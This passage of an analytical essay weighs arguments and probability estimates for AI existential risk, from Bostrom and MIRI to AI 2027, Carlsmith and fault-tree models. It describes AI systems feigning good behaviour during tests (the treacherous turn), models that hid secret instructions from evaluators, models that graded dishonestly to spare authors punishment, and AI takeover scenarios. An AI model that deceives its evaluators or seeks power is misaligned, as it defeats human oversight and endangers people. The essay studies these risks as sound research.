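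Bostrom lists several exceptions to the thesis. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. An agent that faces rivals of similar strength may also have to limit what it acquires. So the reasons for unlimited acquisition are strongest for an AI that already has the decisive advantage described in the premise about power. If that premise fails, this one becomes weaker.

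Goertzel objected that nobody knows how wide "a wide range" is. It might be 90% of the AI systems that people could realistically build, or 1%. He also suspected that Bostrom was projecting human concerns onto machines, like a dog who assumes that future super-dogs will mainly want meat. Studying current AI systems can't settle the matter, since none of them is in a position to acquire resources without limit.

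The fact that humans are made of atoms doesn't mean an AI would bother to take them. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that humans keep monkeys around, even though eliminating them might serve our aims better. *But why would the AI kill us?* answers a similar point about horses. It argues that the horses that remain after losing their economic use are there because some people like having them around, and that nobody has solved the problem of getting an AI to feel that way about people. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that an AI could kill us without wanting our atoms. If it built machinery fast enough, the waste products and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

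These replies show how an indifferent superintelligence could cause extinction. But people who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it would be to do so. Christiano's 2023 estimates, for instance, implied about a 50% chance that most people would survive an AI takeover.

### Testing and the treacherous turn

One objection to the argument is that developers would discover any danger by testing an AI before releasing it, and would then fix the AI or shut it down.

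In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom replies with a story whose moral is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In the story, AI systems gradually take over driving and other work. They cause some accidents at first, but these become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. Then a research group develops a far more general AI and tests it in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, with fatal results.

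Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then begins to reshape the world according to its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. A dangerous AI and a safe one both have reason to behave well during testing, so good behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. An AI might pretend to be friendly until it was strong. Another might not care about its own survival. If it expected its programmers to replace it with a system that had similar goals, it could malfunction in some reassuring way that led them to trust the new system too much.

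In another of his examples, the AI is not deceptive at the start. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even researchers who could read the AI's thoughts during testing would find no hidden plan, because it wouldn't have one yet.

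Danaher found the reply plausible but thought it had a serious drawback. If a dangerous AI can always behave well, it seems that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. We might already have built such an AI without knowing it. He guessed that Bostrom, who reasons in terms of probabilities, would lower his estimate of the danger if a lot of evidence suggested that an AI was safe, but Bostrom doesn't say so in the chapter.

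Suppose that before any tests, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her AI is safe, a 40% chance that it is dangerous and would show it, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would hide it. If the AI passes a test, she can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 50/(50 + 10), or about 83%. That test would be useful, but another hundred of the same kind would leave her at 83%, because a safe AI and a dangerous AI that hides the danger would both pass them all.

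To do better, she needs a different kind of evidence. Danaher's worry therefore applies to repeated tests of behaviour, not to evidence in general. Researchers could examine what happens inside the AI, although that wouldn't help in the sponsor example. They could also study systems too weak to deceive anyone, as Goertzel suggested, and find out which conditions make treacherous behaviour more common.

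Some of that work now exists. *The Problem* cites a January 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. Apollo Research reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. These systems were weak enough for researchers to catch them, so Danaher was too pessimistic if he meant that we could never learn anything. But the Anthropic researchers gave the model its secret instructions deliberately, so the study shows that a model can hide a goal, but not how often ordinary training would produce a goal that a model had reason to hide.

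### From "could" to "would"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than Bostrom. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." *IABIED Book Review* takes this to mean that extinction would be almost certain. The claim is conditional and leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban to prevent it.

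They argue for this mainly with analogies, parables and a long fictional story about an AI called Sable. *The Problem*, which MIRI staff wrote separately and both authors reviewed, makes much the same case more directly. The only probability of its own that MIRI gives there is its research leaders' estimate that the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon. They don't calculate this figure, which summarises their confidence in the argument. The table compares their wording with Bostrom's.

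| Step | Bostrom in 2014 | MIRI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence "may" gain the power to shape the future | It would win a conflict with humanity decisively |
| Goals | It "could easily" have goals unlike ours | It is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals |
| Resources | It "would likely" have reasons to acquire them without limit | It will "predictably" use the planet in ways that we can't survive |
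| Correcting mistakes | Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that an AI is safe | Developers have to succeed "on the first critical try" |

Most of the extra confidence comes from a claim about how developers make modern AI. They adjust a huge network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, instead of writing its goals themselves, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but gave us a taste for sugar and fat. That taste went with good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give an AI goals that similarly match the developers' wishes only until the AI has new options.

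The analogy is a good reason to expect some mismatch, but weaker evidence that the mismatch will be lethal, so Yudkowsky and Soares need another premise. They argue on the book's website, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that very few of the possible ways of caring about people are the right ones. An AI that cared about us a little might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might hold us to the values of the 2020s forever.

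People are still alive in that last example, though. Being stuck with the values of the 2020s could count as an existential catastrophe, but it isn't the outcome in the book's title. The small-target argument is better support for the claim that a good future is unlikely than for the claim that extinction is certain.

The premise about the first critical try is supposed to explain why developers can't fix the problem as they go. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a superintelligence gets out of control, nobody will be left to learn. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the situation to launching a space probe, which engineers can send software updates by radio but can't repair in person. Christiano has objected that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers have only one try with an AI able to take over with the claim that they can't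 learn much from weaker systems beforehand. The first may be true even if the second is false. MIRI answers that many of the important problems don't appear until an AI has a real chance to take over.

### Does a capable AI have to want anything?

The argument also requires a superintelligence to pursue goals over long periods. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that it would. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to have a similar doubt. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls telling Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He has since read their book and now considers his old arguments common first thoughts that others answered long ago. He is still far too uncertain to recommend a position.

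MIRI argues that an AI doesn't need feelings or desires to be dangerous. The chess program Stockfish has neither, but it plays relentlessly to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. In MIRI's view, solving any long and difficult problem takes the same persistence, so companies that want AI to do such work will end up building persistent systems. Stockfish shows that persistence doesn't require feelings, but its goal is confined to the chessboard and it doesn't resist being closed.

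Changing Lanes admits that a recent experiment by Anthropic counts somewhat against its own criticism. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time. When Anthropic said that positive judgements would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models were apparently pursuing an outcome unrelated to accurate grading. The experiment doesn't show whether they have any aim that lasts beyond a single task, and sparing someone from punishment is a very different aim from controlling the world's resources.

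The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) criticizes the book more carefully in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that an AI with alien motives would be dangerous if it pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could, but he doesn't think developers need to build an AI like that. He thinks an AI with strange motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AI of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help people make later systems safe.

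If he is right, developers have to make an AI follow instructions reliably, even when it could get away with disobeying, but they don't have to hit the small target of giving it exactly the right concern for humanity. MIRI would say that this obedience can't last, because an AI able to carry out long and difficult projects will treat human interference as one more obstacle. The disagreement is about whether an AI can do that kind of work without acquiring long-term goals of its own. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

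## What do scenarios show, and how can they mislead?

Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable is one of many scenarios of AI catastrophe. People write such scenarios to prove that an outcome is possible, to list the ways it could happen, or to predict what will happen. One coherent story is enough to prove that an outcome is possible, but a list has to be complete and a prediction has to be probable. A story that serves one purpose well may therefore be useless for another.

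### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known scenario in the field is a claim about what is possible. In his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose only goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later explains that this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. The AI would then start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

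Bostrom used the paperclip example to argue against the assumption that an AI would have humanlike motives. One counterexample is enough for that, and a silly goal makes a better one than a sensible goal, so it doesn't matter that a real company would never ask a superintelligence for paperclips. But the example is no reason to expect this outcome. In the same passage, Bostrom describes two other ways to get the goals wrong. The creators might build an AI that serves only themselves, or the AI might produce a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He doesn't say which of the three is most likely.

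People have added details in retelling the story. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a version in which the AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. Bostrom mentioned neither in 2003, although presumably nobody on Earth would survive if the AI converted the whole planet.

### Listing the ways AI could kill everyone

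People who hear that AI might kill everyone often ask how. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, try to answer them. They classify events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and tell one story for each class.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
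|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically. Each response triggers another, until a world war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. |
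| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end rehearses its attack in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| AI | AI systems seize power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and harvest the survivors as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman say that any such event will fit at least one class, and they put events that fit several in the first class that fits. The classes separate events by intention, not by technical cause. For example, if a paperclip maximiser's factories kill people as a side effect, the event belongs in the first class, but if the AI kills them deliberately so that they can't interfere, it belongs in the last, even though the programmers made the same mistake in both cases.

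The classes may be complete, but each contains countless courses of events besides the five stories, and these would remain possible even if a government made all five stories impossible. Critch and Tsimerman also don't say how probable any class is. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because nobody is killed, and their definition excludes every existential catastrophe that most people survive.

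### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

A list of disasters can also leave out slow ones. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. She finds this picture in the work of Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers a permanent collapse.

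Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems can make one another worse. For instance, a distrusted government will find it harder to organise the response to a blackout. Kasirzadeh argues that in a society this fragile, even a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one system to the next.

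Kasirzadeh argues that these dangers together might destroy a country that could survive any one of them, such as an attack on its power grid or mass unemployment. Someone who assessed the dangers one at a time would probably dismiss them all. If the country collapsed, an observer might blame the final shock, even though a healthier society would have recovered from it within weeks.

Critch and Tsimerman's list includes gradual disasters as well as sudden ones. In their first story, people lose economic and political power over several years before they starve. But a reader who thinks of AI risk only as a single terrible event will tend to treat propaganda or job losses as a separate subject, and Kasirzadeh gives a good reason to treat them as part of the same one.

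She calls her scenario a thought experiment, and like the paperclip maximiser, it mainly shows that something could happen. To show that an accumulative catastrophe is likely, one would need evidence that AI does damage faster than societies can repair it and that the collapse would be permanent. Permanence is harder to establish, because countries have often rebuilt after wars and depressions.

### Counting each route once

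Adding up the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe can easily count some futures twice. Suppose you give a 6% probability to existential catastrophes that involve a misaligned AI and a 5% probability to those that involve human misuse. Some futures involve both, perhaps because terrorists release an AI that then escapes their control. If those futures have a probability of 3%, the total is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8%, not 11%.

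Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid the problem by splitting the total with a yes-or-no question: does an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation occur? Misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers can all contribute to either branch, and to one another. But any given future has only one answer to the question, so the two branches can't overlap:

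P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

An existential outcome here means human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future. A future with more than one of these still counts only once.

The last term in the formula, which is easy to forget, includes futures in which people hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they have no realistic way to take control back. People might be healthy and prosperous throughout. Kasirzadeh's scenario would normally belong in the other branch because, although it builds up slowly, it ends in a collapse.

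Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 20%, that a quarter of such catastrophes have an existential outcome, and that the chance of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe is 3%. The total chance of an existential outcome is then 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.03, or 8%. Counting only the outcomes that follow a catastrophe would give 5%. Christiano used the same method in his 2023 estimates. He counted mass death "without a takeover" separately, which let him add it to his takeover figure.

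### *AI 2027*, a prediction in the form of a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group he founded. It tells a story with specific dates, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By late 2027, its Agent-4 system has made that research fifty times faster, but the company can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned. With a Chinese rival two months behind, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills humanity.

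The dates in *AI 2027* suggest more confidence than its team had. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland presented the story as the team's "best guess". Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was the single most likely year, but that the team's median dates were later. He compared the story to an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means the team saw roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the best guess even though it will probably be wrong.

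The AI Futures Project is also less confident about the later parts of its story. By April 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The project's *About Us* page calls this the last moment that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments would then start to consider extreme moves. The decision about Agent-4 and both endings come later. Many journalists still reported the story as a confident prediction. The project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saying it was "highly uncertain" about when AGI would arrive.

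*AI 2027* contains many dates and quantities, so it can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%.

In November the authors decided that the story had underestimated something important, how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their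 own model had given this less than a 4% chance.

They revised their forecasts sharply. All of them now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

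These probabilities are about how quickly AI will improve, not about the story as a whole. The authors expect superhuman researchers in 2027, but that doesn't mean they expect the ending in which everyone dies. The forecasts also depend heavily on METR's report, which the authors call their biggest single source of evidence. METR would not have been surprised if the speed of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

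### The conjunction problem

Adding details to a prediction makes it less likely to come true. Suppose that a story contains five details, each of which has an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones:

| Details that have to be right | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

Each step is likely, but the whole story will be wrong about two times out of three. The calculation holds even if the steps are related, because each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones happened. This is known as the conjunction problem, after the logical term for a claim that several things are all true.

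Vivid detail often makes a scenario seem more likely to readers. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges this danger in the group's own work, which includes *AI 2027*. It warns that people can overestimate a scenario written in painstaking detail because they can picture it more easily than the scenarios nobody wrote. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. A story also hides which parts its author is sure of, because stating probabilities in the narrative would be awkward. The paper gives the example of writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

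A single scenario can also distort later judgements. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) discusses anchoring, in which a person's first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners use only one scenario.

Authors can't always solve the problem by leaving details out. A story about a misaligned AI, for example, has to give the AI some goals. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland gave the particular goals in *AI 2027* perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. By that estimate, a takeover by an AI with those goals can't be more than about 20% likely, however convincing the rest of the story is.

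### Many improbable routes

But an AI with different goals might also take over. The total risk includes every route to catastrophe, so a low probability for one scenario is little evidence that the total is low. Forty mutually exclusive scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each add up to 20%. Similarly, a doctor can be confident that a 95-year-old patient will die within ten years, even though any detailed account of how and when is almost certain to be wrong.

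This reply defeats the argument that AI catastrophe must be unlikely because each story about it is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the stories' combined probability is high. Any detailed story in which everything goes well is just as improbable, and there may be a great many of those too. The risk depends on how much probability the bad stories have together compared with the good ones, which nobody can find out by writing more stories.

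The routes may also share a requirement. If all forty depend on somebody building superintelligence by 2040, and there is a 30% chance of that, their combined probability by that date can't exceed 30%. Adding a forty-first route with the same requirement doesn't raise this limit. For the same reason, a critic who wants to lower the total should dispute a step that most of the routes need. Arguing that China wouldn't steal OpenBrain's AI in the way the story describes would barely lower it.

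### Scenarios as planning tools

A scenario can also help people prepare, even if it is improbable. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) takes an example from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden. Strategic planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what form that computing would take in the 1980s and 1990s. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still failed to warn them about laptops and game consoles. Harford concludes that they should have thrown away their graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer". He asks whether swapping P(doom) figures is any better a way to start a conversation about preventing disaster.

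The example is a good argument for scenarios but a weaker one against probabilities. The planners hadn't thought to ask how much of the market small computers would take. Once they had, they could have estimated it, and they would have needed some such estimate before reorganising the company. A 10% P(doom) leaves a similar gap, since a government can't tell from it whether to prepare for an engineered disease, an escaped AI or a gradual loss of control. Critch and Tsimerman point out that these call for different preventive measures.

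Scenarios can also expose faults in a plan. While writing a follow-up to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. The team noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without a way to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology, and also changed its real policy priorities. The plan had this gap whether or not the story comes true. But the team doesn't claim that a plan is good just because it works in one plausible story. It compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which is necessary but not enough to win the contract.

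The team has also run more than 30 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which players take over the story in April 2027. Most sessions end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. A few have escalated into a third world war. The proportion of sessions that end badly depends on the players and the rules, so it isn't an estimate of the risk, but the sessions are useful because they illustrate more outcomes than the two endings in the original.

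Other planners start with several futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends evaluating each strategy across a range of plausible scenarios to complement forecasting. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five futures for British policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* describes another five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

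If a policy does well in all five futures, a government can adopt it without deciding which future is most likely. But many policies do well in only some of them. A long pause in AI development might save everyone in a future with an intelligence explosion, but in an AI winter it would delay useful technology for little benefit. To decide on such a policy, the government still has to estimate how likely each future is.

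## How is a probability calculated from a chain of steps?

The quickest way to estimate the risk from AI is to weigh everything you know and pick a number. Toby Ord did roughly this in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he gave a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

Ord understood the overall view of experts to be that people had about a 1 in 2 chance of developing AI in the coming century that could outperform humans at almost every task. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 5 if they did. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 1 in 10. Someone who accepts Ord's 1 in 5 but is now nearly sure that such AI will arrive this century would get an overall chance close to 1 in 5.

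James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, complained that Toby Ord never explains where his numbers come from. Ord wrote that they "aren't simply an encapsulation of the information and argumentation" in his chapters on the risks, so readers can't check them against those chapters. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord also doesn't say exactly which catastrophes he means by "unaligned AI". The same post points out that a high estimate can be too high by a much larger factor than it can be too low. If the estimate is 10%, the true risk could be a hundredth of that but at most ten times as high.

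Fodor's own estimate is lower still. He split the catastrophe into four steps. He gave a 50% chance that somebody develops AGI within a century, and then 10% each to the AI gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to use it, and either causing extinction or staying in control permanently:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's estimate is 1 in 2,000, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure. He gave an AI only a 10% chance of gaining power because he doubted that power comes from intelligence. Stalin and Hitler rose by taking over existing institutions, and neither was among the great minds of his generation. Fodor also thought that an AI might settle for "good enough", as people often do, and that its goals could change after it took control.

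Fodor told readers not to take his figures very seriously, but readers can see which one they disagree with. An AI safety researcher who replied to him online gave the same steps 80%, 5%, 30% and 99%, which multiply to about 1.2%. The 5% was so low because the researcher expected many AI systems to exist side by side, with none able to dominate alone. The researcher then replaced the two middle steps with a single one, in which a large share of the world's AI systems want power and can seize it by coordinating. The researcher gave that step 10%, and the total rose to about 8%. It rose because Fodor's steps had left out the kind of takeover the researcher thought most likely, not because the researcher had become more worried.

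### Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting a catastrophe into steps like this is called decomposition. Carlsmith (2021) did it in much more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems with flawed goals would seek power over people and cause an existential catastrophe.

He was concerned with what he called APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). These need not be superintelligent, but they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

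| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
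| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result most. Carlsmith gave the first because he was unsure how hard it would be to build safe systems and expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. The second is for permanent disempowerment. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and that people might still respond effectively after losing that much, though he thought the situation would look dire by then.

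He rounded the answer to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He left out cases in which people misuse an obedient AI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises he had changed. Raising both 40% figures to 60% would be enough to pass 10%, since the product becomes 11.6%. Lowering both to 25% gives 2%, so two people who disagree moderately about two hard questions can differ nearly sixfold about the risk. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

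Carlsmith's probability for the first premise, that APS systems become feasible by 2070, now looks dated. Anyone who shares the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the next few years would put it close to 100%. If the other probabilities stay the same, the overall estimate rises from 5% to about 8%, which is also the risk Carlsmith's original estimates imply if APS systems do become feasible by 2070.

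### Fault trees

A chain shows only events that must all happen. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, which can also show alternatives. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants, among other things. The disaster is at the top, and the branches below it show which combinations of events would cause it. Events joined by AND must all happen to cause the event above them, while any one of the events joined by OR is enough.

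Barrett and Baum joined six conditions by AND:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that is able to start doing this.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

The seed AI branch then splits into alternatives joined by OR, because people might design the AI from scratch, copy a whole human brain into a computer, or find some other way. Copying a brain splits into steps joined by AND, because researchers would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run the model.

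To find the probability that several independent events all happen (AND), you multiply their probabilities. To find the probability that at least one of them happens (OR), you multiply the probabilities that each *doesn't* happen and subtract the result from one. Suppose people have a 50% chance of designing a seed AI from scratch, a 10% chance of making one by copying a brain and a 5% chance of finding another way. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 57%.

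These numbers are only an example. Barrett and Baum gave none because they thought rigorous estimates would take much more research. Even without numbers, a tree can show a government where a safety measure might work. All six conditions are necessary for this kind of catastrophe, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with an AI that improves slowly, but not with one that improves too fast for anyone to react.

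The tree also shows where the experts don't know how the steps combine. Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or while it is doing so. Nobody knows whether one success would be enough or both are necessary, so Barrett and Baum joined the two failures with a gate marked "AND/OR?". If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% when one success is enough and 51% when both are necessary. More precise estimates of the two 30% figures wouldn't help much in determining which case applies.

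The gates are also easy to mix up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* people not containing it. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50% chance, containment would have a 75% chance of failing with "or" and a 25% chance with "and".

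### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
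- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as an illustration and also calculate the risk for people with other views. The middle columns show each story's chance of succeeding if the ones before it have failed.

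| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and put this person's risk estimate at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.

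Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They support this with a challenge to optimists. If you are 80% confident that one of the plateaus will save us, there is still a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, you must then be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment, given the difficulties they find with both. Some AI researchers would readily make it, and the arithmetic can't prove them wrong, because it only shows how confident they need to be.

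The 5% matches Carlsmith's original estimate, but the two aren't comparable. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070. The longer period makes both plateaus much less likely to save us, because a scientific obstacle or a worldwide ban would have to last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as "destroyed" if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith probably would, since he gives a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. They also include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which he leaves out.

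### How the framing changes the answer

The survival stories and Carlsmith's premises have the same mathematical structure. A technical plateau, for instance, is roughly what happens if his first premise is false. But the two versions place the burden of proof differently. A critic of Carlsmith can doubt his premises one at a time without saying what will happen instead. Cappelen and colleagues want the critic to say how humanity will survive, and they point out that survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction.

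The number of steps also affects the result. Many people are reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities to anything uncertain. If you describe the catastrophe as a chain of ten necessary steps, someone who never goes above 90% or below 10% for each one can't arrive at a total higher than 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If you describe it as ten independent routes, any of which is enough, the same person can't arrive at a total lower than 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

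So a person can get the number they want by adding steps to lower it or routes to raise it. The survival stories sound like an argument for high risk, yet each extra story lowers the estimated risk. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut it from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other ways to survive, but leave it to the reader to add them.

To check for this problem, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), it is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he was already used to the old numbers when he chose the new ones and was trying to be consistent. Estimates from someone who had never seen the longer version would be a better test.

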